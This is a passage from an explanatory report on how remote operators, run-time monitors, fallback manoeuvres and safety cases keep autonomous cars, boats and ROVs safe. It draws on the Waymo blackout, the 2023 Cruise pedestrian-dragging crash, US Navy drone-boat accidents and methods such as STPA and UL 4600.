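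Waymo gave a fuller public account over time. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company told California's regulator in January 2026 that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". At a city hearing on 2 March, Waymo apologised and took full responsibility for its communication failures on the evening of the blackout. It still declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote operators it had for its fleet, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

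Waymo described several changes at the hearing, including better staffing during major incidents and a way to put urgent problems first. The most important change is that it can now tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so cars no longer need to request confirmation at each dark traffic light. This prevents the surge of simultaneous requests, which no realistic number of extra agents could do, but it also removes a human check in unusual conditions. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can manage without that check, but Waymo has not said how many of them followed an agent's confirmation. The message also would not help in an emergency where cars need confirmation about something else, such as rubble in the road after an earthquake.

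Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". That fits Waymo's explanation, although the software's requests for confirmation were half of the problem. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance. A California law already gave companies until 1 July 2026 to provide a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. The wait in Waymo's dispatcher queue had been about 100 times as long.

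### What the disclosed ratios count

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff, including how often they intervene and how many vehicles each person handles. All seven replied, but only Waymo said how many people it had on duty. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, named its two centres but gave no headcount. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by Markey's office, reports that none of the seven would disclose how often remote staff help the vehicles.

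Waymo has 70 agents on duty at a time for its fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. The fleet presumably includes some cars that are charging or parked. According to Waymo's letter, agents do not monitor vehicles. Each request goes to any available agent certified for that kind of task, the exchange typically lasts seconds, and the agent then returns to the pool. Some reports wrongly give 70 as the total number of agents employed. Keeping 70 on duty day and night takes at least 294 people working 40-hour weeks.

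The 70 agents also have different skills. About half are in the Philippines, and only a specialist team in the United States responds to collisions and talks to the police. Fewer than 70 agents are therefore available for the hardest cases, and the company doesn't disclose how many.

Waymo's figures imply that agents spend at most 106 seconds helping on an average ride. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the fleet gives about 400,000 rides in that time. The true average must be lower because agents are sometimes idle. According to the letter, the cars resolve most of their requests themselves before an agent answers. This supports Waymo's claim that agents do not drive the cars, but it is little evidence of what happens when the cars do need an answer.

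If Tesla published a ratio, it would not be comparable to Waymo's. Tesla's letter describes operators who take requests from a queue, much as Waymo's do, but who can also drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort. An operator who is driving one car cannot help another, so even a few such cases would lengthen the average interaction considerably.

According to its letter, Zoox tracks how busy its remote staff are and, if they are overloaded, brings in more of them, moves requests to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. Reducing the fleet shortens the queue of requests when demand builds up slowly, but it helps less in a sudden power cut, when the cars are already on the road.

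Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This suggests that the software has learned to get round them, but these percentages don't show whether the total number of requests has fallen.

The senator's report emphasizes transmission delay, which the companies said averaged between 100 and at least 300 milliseconds each way. Delay matters if an agent is looking at an outdated picture. But in San Francisco, cars stood still for minutes because no agent was free, so for remote assistance the wait for an agent can matter far more than transmission delay.

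Companies that operate at sea disclose even less. Ocean Infinity says in Marine Technology News that one control centre can run several of its surveillance vessels in the Middle East at once, but a control centre may have any number of people in it. Gilissen (2026), in *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet*, describes the industry as beginning to move from one operator per vessel to several vessels per operator. He warns about overloading operators with data and says they must be able to take control of any vessel at any time. One person could not do this if two vessels were in trouble at once. The captain with ten ferries in *Foundation models on the bridge* was a scenario, and the five participants took control of only one real boat.

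Current ROV work is far from such ratios. DeepOcean recently managed a subsea intervention from shore for the first time, at a field in the Norwegian Sea. According to Offshore's *ROV operations advancing through remote execution and newbuild investment*, the company supervised one ROV from its centre in Haugesund while a crew operated a second from a vessel. The arrangement spared a supervisor and an engineer a 14-day trip, but it did not put one person in charge of both ROVs.

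Drone light shows have some of the highest ratios of aircraft to pilots, with one pilot overseeing hundreds of drones. The organisers work out every path beforehand and keep the public at a distance, so the pilot's main decision is whether to stop the show. A delivery company could not plan flights over a city using such a ratio, because each drone may meet a different problem.

### One operator and several ROVs in simulation

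The boldest claim for ROVs comes from a British project that produced a training simulator. Gordon Meadow, chief executive of the training company SeaBot Maritime, told Marine Technology News that the project had shown for the first time that "one operator can safely and effectively oversee multiple ROVs". The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that researches AI risks, funded the work and lists Meadow as one of the project's three leads, with Caitlin Bentley of King's College London and David Wavell of Frontier Robotics.

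The simulator suits the question well. GRi Simulations modelled a Saab Seaeye Falcon, a small electric ROV, inspecting monopiles at an offshore wind farm. The program places corrosion, marine growth, damaged anodes and cable defects at random, so an operator cannot memorise their locations. Trainers can change the current, the silt and the sonar noise, and can make the autopilot or a camera fail. The simulated tether moves realistically, and the program detects collisions. Frontier Robotics connected its navigation software, which it had tried in small tanks, to the simulator.

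The announcement omits how many ROVs each operator supervised, how many operators took part and how long they worked. It also does not report the number of collisions or missed defects, or whether the team deliberately caused any failures while one person was in charge of several vehicles. No academic report with these numbers appears to be public as of October 2026. King's College London's *King's scientists receive government funding to enable smooth transition* (2025) describes the project's aims before it had results, and the conference talk summary in ITEC's *Evolving human-AI competencies* (2026) contains only four general statements about training and trust.

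Meadow's company is now turning the platform into commercial training, so it has an interest in the result. His phrase "for the first time" is also hard to assess because Abdullah and colleagues cite earlier work in which a surface vehicle connected one operator to several ROVs during pipeline inspection. He may mean that nobody had previously shown this to be safe, and that part of the claim most needs numbers to support it.

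The project's aims are in tension. Bentley's team wants to keep experienced operators from losing their skills as software takes over, but it also hopes to show that newcomers could qualify with much less experience than the decades some current qualifications require. An operator responsible for several ROVs would need those skills most when two of them failed together, and a newcomer might never have practised controlling even one by hand.

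A convincing test would compare collisions, missed defects and waiting times as each operator supervises one, two and then four ROVs. It would also include faults that affect several vehicles at once. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) recommends a similar test for remote ship operators, who would have to prove their competence in simulators with several vessels, poor sensor data, delayed communication and emergency handovers. The test would need many runs, because twenty missions without a collision would still be consistent with a true rate of one collision in seven missions.

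## Monitors, safety limits and fallback actions

Even an operator supervising only one ROV may take over too late to stop it from hitting a foundation, so onboard software has to respond first. If a learned component is steering, that response should still work when the component is wrong.

Engineers call the usual solution *run-time assurance*. They let the learned component steer, but put simpler software between it and the thrusters to check each command and take over if necessary. The vehicle's safety then depends mainly on the simpler software, which is much easier to test and prove correct than a neural network.

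### A simple controller in reserve

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a design called Simplex, which has two controllers. One is complex and performs well, but nobody can fully verify it. The other is simple and performs worse, but engineers can verify it. A rule decides which of them is in charge. One of Sha's examples was the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller for normal use and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747.

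ASTM International, a standards body, applied the same idea to drones in its standard F3269 in 2017 and extended it to other aircraft in 2021. On an ROV, one cycle of such a system would go roughly like this:

1. An input manager collects the sensor readings and rejects any that are stale or implausible.
2. The learned controller proposes a movement.
3. A safety monitor predicts whether the movement would keep the ROV within its limits.
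4. If it would, a switch passes the command to the thrusters.
5. If not, the switch hands control to a recovery function, which might stop the ROV and back it away.

The monitor has to act while recovery is still possible. Suppose the ROV must stay 1 metre from the steel, is approaching at 0.5 m/s and can decelerate at 0.25 m/s². It needs 0.5²/(2 × 0.25) = 0.5 metres to stop. If the monitor and thrusters take half a second to react, it covers another 0.25 metres, so recovery has to begin 1.75 metres from the steel. If a current takes up half the braking force, the stopping distance doubles and recovery has to begin at 2.25 metres. A monitor that ignored the current would switch too late, even if the switch and the recovery function both worked.

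A monitor can be simple because it only has to reject dangerous commands, not find the best one. Its simplicity also limits what it can protect against. A written rule can easily check the distance to the steel, but there is no such rule for whether a dark line is a crack. If there were, engineers would use it instead of the learned detector. Run-time assurance can therefore prevent a collision much more easily than a missed defect.

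A safety limit does not make a poor controller useful. In the underwater benchmark of Wu and colleagues, learned policies often touched the seabed. A minimum height above the seabed might have prevented most of those contacts, but if a policy kept commanding a descent, the vehicle would have hovered at the limit without finishing its task.

The monitor also needs a separate source of information. If it uses the same position estimate as the learned controller, a half-metre error in that estimate affects both. Under the IMO's 2026 ship code, layers of protection should be mostly independent, and designers should consider foreseeable events that could affect several systems at once. On an ROV, a small sonar connected only to the monitor would be more independent than a second program using the same camera.

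Designers also have to decide when the learned controller gets control back. If it regains control as soon as the ROV is within its limits, it may repeat the same mistake, and the two controllers will alternate until someone intervenes. Requiring the ROV to be further inside its limits before the handover, or requiring the operator's approval, prevents this.

### Checking the operating conditions

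A monitor can also check whether the vehicle is still within its operational design domain, the conditions its designers planned for. Under IMO's code, an autonomous or remotely operated system should be able to detect this. For wind and waves, this takes only a sensor and a set limit. The monitor should average out gusts and use a lower limit for resuming work than for stopping, or a boat could stop and restart repeatedly.

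The code defines an operational envelope for the whole ship, separate from the design domain of each system. The envelope covers the ship's capabilities and limitations, including foreseeable faults. If one system leaves its domain but the ship can carry on within its envelope, the ship is in a "degraded state" and need not end its mission. If the ship leaves the envelope, it should enter a fallback state. A ship outside its envelope that has not reached a fallback state is in an "unsafe state". Contingency plans apply when even the fallback fails.

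The same scheme would suit an ROV. When silt blocks the camera's view, the crack detector is outside its domain and the inspection should stop, but the ROV can still return using sonar and its depth gauge. If the sonar also fails, the ROV may have no safe way to continue.

A limit on silt is harder to set than a limit on wind. A turbidity sensor measures how cloudy the water is, but even clear water can contain weed, glare or a type of anode that was not in the crack detector's training data. A list of conditions covers only those that people anticipated when they wrote it.

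### Detecting unfamiliar images

*Out-of-distribution detectors* are programs designed to recognise inputs unlike a network's training data, without a list of possible problems to check for. Some compare the network's internal description of a new image with its descriptions of training images. Others run several separately trained networks and measure how much their outputs differ. A third kind combines the network's raw scores for all its classes into one number, which tends to differ between familiar and unfamiliar images.

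Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured the third kind in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. They took a network trained on small pictures of ten kinds of object, such as ships and frogs, and showed it textures, house numbers, scenes and other images it had not learned. They set the threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of familiar pictures. At that setting, the network's ordinary confidence score also accepted an average of 51% of the unfamiliar ones. Their own score accepted 33%, and about 3% after they also trained the network on a large collection of assorted other images.

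Newer methods have improved on these results, but an ROV's detector has a harder task, because steel seen through silt looks much more like clean steel than a house number looks like a frog. The 3% result also depended on having suitable examples of unfamiliar images, which an ROV company may lack for conditions it has not foreseen.

A detector that rejects 5% of familiar images and checks one image a second raises 180 false alarms an hour. If the ROV backed away at every alarm, it could hardly inspect anything. Reducing the rate to 1% would leave 36 false alarms an hour but let more unfamiliar images through. A reasonable design might mark a single flagged image for later review, slow the ROV after several in a row, and make it retreat only if the alarms continue.

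This kind of detector flags unfamiliar images, including some that the network classifies correctly, such as a crack under unusual weed. It would raise no alarm if the network missed a crack in an ordinary picture. It reduces the risk of using a learned component but cannot be the only safeguard near the steel.

### A speed limit near the steel

A limit on speed near the structure can work without interpreting any images. Let d be the distance to the steel in metres, and let

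h = d − 1

so that h is zero when the ROV is 1 metre away. The software then limits the approach speed, in metres per second, to

approach speed ≤ 0.5h

The ROV can move freely when it is far from the steel, must slow down as it gets closer, and may not go any closer than 1 metre. The last column below shows what happens if the sonar reading is 0.4 metres too high.

| True distance | h | Correct limit | Limit with the faulty sonar |
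|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2 m | 1 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| 2 m | 1 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.7 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.25 m/s | 0.45 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 m | 0 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.6 m | −0.4 m | Back away at 0.2 m/s | 0 m/s |

Control engineers call h a *barrier function*. The limit changes only commands that are too fast. In the earlier example of shared control, averaging slowed a pilot's approach only from 0.4 to 0.3 metres per second when the software commanded a stop. The limit would leave the same pilot command unchanged at 2 metres from the steel, reduce it to 0.25 metres per second at 1.5 metres and reduce it to zero at 1 metre. It does not affect sideways movement or movement away from the steel.

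If the pilot keeps pushing the joystick forward, h shrinks at a rate of 0.5h per second and so halves every 1.4 seconds. Starting at 3 metres, the ROV is 2 metres from the steel after 1.4 seconds, 1.5 metres after 2.8 seconds and 1.25 metres after 4.2 seconds. In theory it never quite reaches 1 metre.

A distance limit works only if the distance is measured accurately. If an ROV is programmed to stop 1 metre from a surface but its faulty sonar reads 0.4 metres too far, the software will follow its rule exactly and the ROV will stop at 0.6 metres. Designers can allow for this error by setting the limit at 1.4 metres, but a larger safety margin can make the inspection worse. If the sonar can also read 0.4 metres too near, the ROV will sometimes stop 1.8 metres away. In the murky water of the earlier example, the contrast of a faint crack would then fall from 3.7 grey levels to 1.7.

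The thrusters must also be strong enough to slow the ROV as quickly as the limit requires. An ROV that can slow down by only 0.2 m/s² needs 2.5 metres to stop from 1 metre per second. If it reached that speed 3 metres from the steel, it would stop only half a metre from it. Replacing 0.5 with 0.3 in the formula lowers the limit at 3 metres to 0.6 metres per second. Following the limit from there never requires braking harder than 0.18 m/s², which is within this ROV's capability.

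A short delay does less harm than a constant measurement error because the ROV moves slowly near the limit. The formula has the same form as the equation for delayed steering, where the error dies out without overshoot if the gain multiplied by the delay is at most 1/e. With a gain of 0.5 per second, the delay can be up to about 0.7 seconds. In this simple model, a sonar reading that arrives half a second late is therefore tolerable, but a frozen reading is not.

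The limit has to apply to speed relative to the steel, not the water. With a current of 0.2 metres per second towards the foundation, a drifting ROV exceeds the limit at any distance below 1.4 metres, so its thrusters have to push it away. The monitor also needs a rule for missing echoes. No echo can mean open water or a broken sonar, and software that always assumes open water will remove the limit when the sonar fails.

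### Where to go after a failure

After a monitor intervenes or the vehicle's heartbeat timer shows that the link is lost, the vehicle needs a safe fallback action. The best action depends on the vehicle and its surroundings.

| Vehicle and place | Likely first action | What the action requires | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROV in open water | Hover | Thrusters and a speed or position reading | The current is too strong |
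| ROV beside a foundation | Back away, then hover | Knowledge of which way is clear | The tether snags behind it |
| Underwater vehicle without a tether | Surface | Buoyancy or a weight it can drop | It comes up under a ship |
| Drone over fields | Return, or land if the battery is low | A position, and enough charge | It hits an obstacle on the way |
| Drone over a crowd | Continue to a clear place, then land | A position and a list of landing places | The battery runs out first |
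| Crewless boat in a shipping lane | Continue out of the lane, then stop | Working collision avoidance | It crosses another ship's path |
| Driverless car in a city street | Stop | Brakes | It blocks an ambulance, or another car hits it from behind |
| Driverless car on a railway crossing | Continue until clear | Steering and a view of the road | It hits something beyond the tracks |

Stopping is the obvious fallback for a car, which needs no power to stay still, but it is harder for other vehicles. A drone uses most of its energy staying in the air, and a fixed-wing drone cannot stop at all. A hovering ROV depends on its thrusters and position estimate, and a stopped boat drifts. Any stopped vehicle can also become an obstacle. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes that the car industry's term "minimal risk condition" means only a stable, stopped condition intended to reduce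 the risk of a crash, so the remaining risk need not be minimal.

Waiting for a lost link to recover can use up the energy a vehicle needs to get back. If a drone can fly for 20 minutes and loses its link after 10, when it is 8 minutes from home, it can hover for at most 2 minutes, and less if it needs a reserve for wind. Returning to the stored launch point can also fail if the drone took off from a boat. If the boat has moved at 2 metres per second for 15 minutes, that point is 1.8 kilometres behind it, and the drone would fly back to open water.

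Autopilots generally let users choose among these actions in advance. ArduSub, the open-source software that many BlueROV2 vehicles use, can issue a warning, switch off the thrusters, hold depth or surface if it loses contact with the control station. Switching off the thrusters is harmless for a vehicle that floats slowly upwards in a tank, but risky for one underneath a platform.

Under the IMO's code, ship designers should define fallback states beforehand, assess their risks and make them testable. Some ships may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time. The plan for each state also has to cover how the ship stays safe in it and how it recovers. The ship should notify its crew and remote operators when it enters a fallback state.

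A crewless boat with an ROV on a tether needs a joint plan. If the link to shore fails and the boat's fallback is to go home while the ROV's is to hover, the boat will drag the ROV behind it, perhaps around the monopile. A safer sequence is for the ROV to back away from the steel while the boat holds position, and for the boat to leave only after its winch has recovered the ROV. Before the dive, the team would have to decide

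- how long a link failure must last before the sequence begins;
- which action takes priority if two faults occur together;
- what the boat does if it can't hold position or the winch jams;
- whether it may cut the tether, and in what circumstances;
- who can end the fallback and restart the mission.

The second and third questions matter because a fallback may need the equipment that has failed. A boat that has lost its satellite position cannot use it to hold station or find the harbour. It may have to drift or keep a steady heading by compass, and the safer choice depends on how close the turbines are.

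### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a fallback manoeuvre seriously worsened an accident in San Francisco. An unoccupied driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was waiting at a red light. A human-driven Nissan was beside it, in the lane nearer the centre of the road. When the light turned green, both cars moved off towards an empty pedestrian crossing on the far side of the junction. A second or two later, a pedestrian stepped onto the crossing against her signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane but stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

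Koopman reconstructed what followed from investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car, now at 19.1 mph, sends commands to steer and brake |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software classifies the collision as a side impact |
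| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 5.8 | Its software detects wheel slip and begins another stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

The car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) confirms that the immediate cause of the dragging was the software's decision to pull over, made after it wrongly classified the collision as a lateral one. After a collision, the software chose between staying still and pulling over, depending partly on where the impact was, who was involved and how severe it seemed. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering consultancy Exponent found that the car also failed to detect where the woman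 was and misjudged its own location when it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

Exponent identified no hardware or software component that had stopped working as designed. The pull-over was a safety feature, but choosing it appropriately depended on the software's assessment of the collision, which was wrong. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify or track them.

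A cruder check eventually stopped the car. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion and one front wheel spun, so the software entered a degraded mode that brought the car gradually to a halt. Otherwise, the pull-over could have continued for up to 100 feet. The check detected that the wheels and the car were not moving as they should, but not that a person was under the car.

Remote staff could not have prevented the pull-over, because it began about a twentieth of a second after the car stopped. They connected within five seconds of the impact and saw that the car was already moving. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed their permission to move, since its recent data suggested it might have hit a pedestrian and lost track of her. Such a rule would sometimes leave a car blocking a lane after a minor bump, but waiting is much safer when someone may be underneath the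 car.

Fox Business reports Exponent's conclusion that the car could not have predicted the accident. Koopman notes Exponent's calculation that the car would have avoided hitting the pedestrian if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns predicting the accident and the second concerns how quickly the car reacted. Koopman also criticises the software for ignoring the risk when its predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision.

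Cruise estimated that its software's error could contribute to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. For a fleet driving a million miles a month, that would be once every 10 months to 8 years. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said that, with the update, the car in the first collision would have stayed still.

What Cruise told regulators remains partly disputed. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, alleging that the company had not disclosed the dragging or shown the full video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and GM, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with another state regulator. The firm found that more than 100 employees knew of the dragging before the first meetings with officials, but that Cruise did not point it out in several of those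 meetings. It concluded that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video, though connection problems probably disrupted playback in three meetings. The firm could not establish conclusively which video the department had seen, and it did not interview the regulators.

Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet on 26 October 2023. GM stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Two US Navy test accidents

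Much less is certain about two accidents with uncrewed boats in California in the summer of 2025. The first happened in Channel Islands Harbor on 23 June, while a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out to a test. The uncrewed boat's engine started, and the boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. Rescuers pulled the captain from the water, and he declined medical attention.

DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes the Navy's preliminary finding that the unmanned vessel had received an "inadvertent command" to turn on its engine. A spokesperson did not answer when the outlet asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command. The Navy also declined to identify the vessel. In *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Dawn, four people familiar with the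 matter said that BlackSea Technologies had built it.

The second accident happened in July, during a Navy test off the coast. One boat stalled, and another ran into its starboard side, shot over its deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes a grey boat adrift and a black one approaching it at high speed. Videos show the collision, but not why the first boat stalled or why the second failed to avoid it. Reuters identified the boats' makers as BlackSea and its rival Saronic.

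The only published explanation of both accidents comes from one anonymous person with direct knowledge of them. The person, speaking to Reuters, blamed a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment. Dawn also reports that the Pentagon's innovation unit paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. The timing of the pause does not prove that this software caused the collision, and L3Harris defended the safety of its product. No official finding on the July accident appears to be public.

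Some safeguards would be useful whichever explanation is right. An interlock that disconnects the engine controls during a tow would block an accidental start command from either a person or a program. If the June boat had such a device, it was not engaged or did not work. The boat that stalled in July was a hazard to the boats around it, so crewless boats operating in a group need a way to warn each other when one stops. The moving boats also need their own obstacle detection and speed limits, because a boat that has lost power or communication may not be able to send a warning.

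After the towing accident, the Navy said it was adding safety procedures but did not name them. It has kept using BlackSea's Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, the type of boat in Reuters' collision video. In July 2026, one took part in the sinking of a retired warship off Hawaii. Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) describes this as the type's first live-fire exercise.

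## Testing and the case for safety

Before sending a vehicle out, a developer has to show that its interlocks, monitors and speed limits work. No single test can show this, so developers combine an analysis of what could go wrong, an argument that they have dealt with it, test results and, later, the vehicle's record in use.

### One unsafe command under a wind turbine

Hazard analysis is the search for ways a system could cause harm. In older methods, analysts go through the parts and work out what happens when each one breaks. These methods can miss accidents like the Cruise crash, in which investigators found no component that had stopped working as designed. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to anticipate such accidents. Analysts using STPA look for commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances, whether or not anything has broken. Leveson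 and John Thomas describe its four steps in the *STPA Handbook* (2018).

For the wind-turbine inspection, the analysts would list the losses they want to prevent, such as damage to the foundation or its power cable. They would then name the hazards that could lead to those losses, such as the ROV getting closer than 1 metre to the steel.

Next, they would draw the control structure. The pilot ashore gives the inspection software a task. The software chooses where to look and sends movement commands to the flight controller, which drives the thrusters. Sonar distances and camera images go back to the software and the pilot.

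In the third step, the analysts ask how each command could be unsafe. STPA has four standard possibilities, shown here for the software's command "move closer".

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The software does not give it when needed | The ROV stays 3 metres away, where the camera cannot show a crack |
| The software gives it when it is dangerous | The ROV is already 1.2 metres from the steel |
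| The software gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The ROV approaches before its tether is clear of an anode |
| The software stops it too soon or continues it too long | The ROV keeps going after it reaches its viewing distance |

The last step is to work out why the software might do this. It might command an approach at 1.2 metres because

- the sonar has frozen at an earlier reading of 2.5 metres;
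- the reading is correct but two seconds old;
- the pilot has nudged the ROV forward, and the software has not updated its position;
- an old approach command has been waiting in the flight controller and only now takes effect.

An ROV moving at 0.5 metres per second with a two-second-old sonar reading may be a metre closer to the steel than its software has calculated. If the software is allowed to approach only on readings less than 0.2 seconds old, that error falls below 10 centimetres. The flight controller also has to discard old commands. Engineers can test both requirements by freezing the sonar and delaying commands.

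STPA does not produce probabilities, and analysts find only the scenarios they think of. An analyst can easily note that a crack detector might mistake barnacles for a crack and send the ROV in for a closer look, but the analysis does not show whether that would happen once a year or ten times a dive.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Developers bring the analysis and the test results together in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people.

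For the inspection, the main claim might be that the ROV will strike a foundation on fewer than 1 in 10,000 dives within its operational design domain. Three of the smaller claims could look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor keeps the ROV at least 1 metre from the steel | Proof of the speed limit, tank tests with a frozen sonar | A sonar error larger than any in the tests |
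| The software detects when the ROV leaves its design domain | Tests of the turbidity sensor and of unfamiliar images | Clear water with an unfamiliar kind of growth |
| The pilot can end the dive at any time | Records of the link, timed drills | A link failure in the middle of a takeover |

People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, so the last column matters most. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Its writers had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they missed the danger that destroyed it.

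The UK Ministry of Defence reorganised its responsibilities for safety after that review. In *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, Spayne, Lacey and colleagues question whether the new arrangement suits AI. One group of authorities certifies that equipment is safe to operate, and another trains crews to operate it safely, much as a British car needs a test certificate and its driver needs a licence. A learned component fits neither system because it makes choices that a trained person used to make, but the people who train crews are not equipped to examine its training data. Spayne and colleagues propose a third certificate, in addition to the other two, for equipment that is "safe to operate itself safely". They were still testing the idea in interviews, but their early conclusion was that some autonomous systems will never qualify. They advise developers to ask first whether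 a job needs autonomy at all.

The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, 2021) shows how to build the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. It has six stages. For a crack detector, they would go roughly as follows:

1. Work out from the hazards what the detector has to contribute to safety.
2. Turn this into a measurable requirement, such as finding 95% of cracks longer than 20 cm in visibility of 1 to 5 metres.
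3. Show that the pictures for training and testing suit the requirement, with enough silt, weed and types of anode.
4. Record how the team trained the network and why it made each choice.
5. Test the network on pictures that the people training it have never seen.
6. Show that it still meets the requirement inside the vehicle, and that the vehicle can cope with its errors.

The fifth stage needs many pictures to measure a detector's accuracy precisely. A detector that finds 190 of 200 test cracks scores 95%, but its true detection rate could be anywhere from 91 to 98%. If only 12 of those cracks were in murky water and it found all 12, its true rate there could still be as low as 74%.

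UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 with Koopman as its main technical author, covers the whole autonomous product. It requires a safety case and lists at length the matters the case must address, so that none is forgotten, but it does not prescribe particular tests. It also requires *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements taken in service that would reveal a false claim in the case. For example, an ROV operator could record every time the vehicle comes within 1 metre of an obstacle. If the safety case predicts one such approach in 100 dives and the operator records five, part of the case is wrong, even though the ROV has hit nothing.

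DNV's recommended practice on AI-enabled systems, RP-0671 (2023), is for industrial users such as shipping and energy companies. It also relies on claims backed by evidence, and it calls for evaluating the AI as part of the system around it. For example, a detector that misses 5% of cracks may be acceptable if an inspector examines every picture but not if nobody does. None of the three documents sets an acceptable failure rate, so the developer has to propose one and then find evidence for it.

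### How many clean dives

The obvious evidence is a long run of dives without a failure. If the true failure rate is p and the dives are independent, the chance of n clean dives in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual practice is to rule out any rate that would make the clean run less than 5% likely. At the boundary,

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean dives, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 1 in 100. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 clean dives. One ROV that dives twice a day would take 41 years, and a fleet of 20 would take two.

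A single failure makes the task longer.

| Failures during the test | Dives needed to show fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 78,000 |

An ROV has to be much more reliable than claimed to have a good chance of passing the test. If the claim is one failure in 10,000 dives, an ROV that just meets it has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 dives without a failure. One that fails a tenth as often still has only a 74% chance.

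The calculation holds only if the dives are independent and typical of future work. Thirty thousand dives around the same foundation in calm, clear water are weak evidence of how a vehicle will perform at a silty site in a strong current. In the NTNU team's docking trials, the ROV docked 13 times in a row in shallow water, but then succeeded in only 22 of its first 30 attempts at 90 metres.

The same arithmetic applies to cars on a larger scale. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND started from the American rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

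### Simulation, scenarios and proof

A simulator can run 30,000 dives in days and repeat rare situations as often as the team likes. But it measures only how often the software fails in the simulator, and more runs don't correct errors in the simulator itself. Tunçay and colleagues' real ROV settled at the wrong angle, probably because of a simplification in their simulator that more simulated dives would not have revealed.

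Simulated results also need information about how often each condition occurs at sea. Suppose the ROV hits the steel on 1 in 20,000 simulated dives in clear water and 1 in 500 in silt. If a tenth of real dives are silty, the overall rate is

0.9/20,000 + 0.1/500 = 0.000245

or about 1 in 4,100. If three-tenths are silty, it is about 1 in 1,600. The software and the simulator are the same in both cases, so someone has to go out and measure the silt.

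Scenario tests check how the vehicle handles a list of difficult situations, such as a snagged tether or a sudden current, instead of measuring an overall rate. In a 2021 study, John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes involving human drivers around Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with the company's software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are impressive, but a list of human crashes contains only the mistakes that people make. It does not include one that Waymo's software later made, when it stopped correctly for a school bus and then moved off to avoid being in the bus's way.

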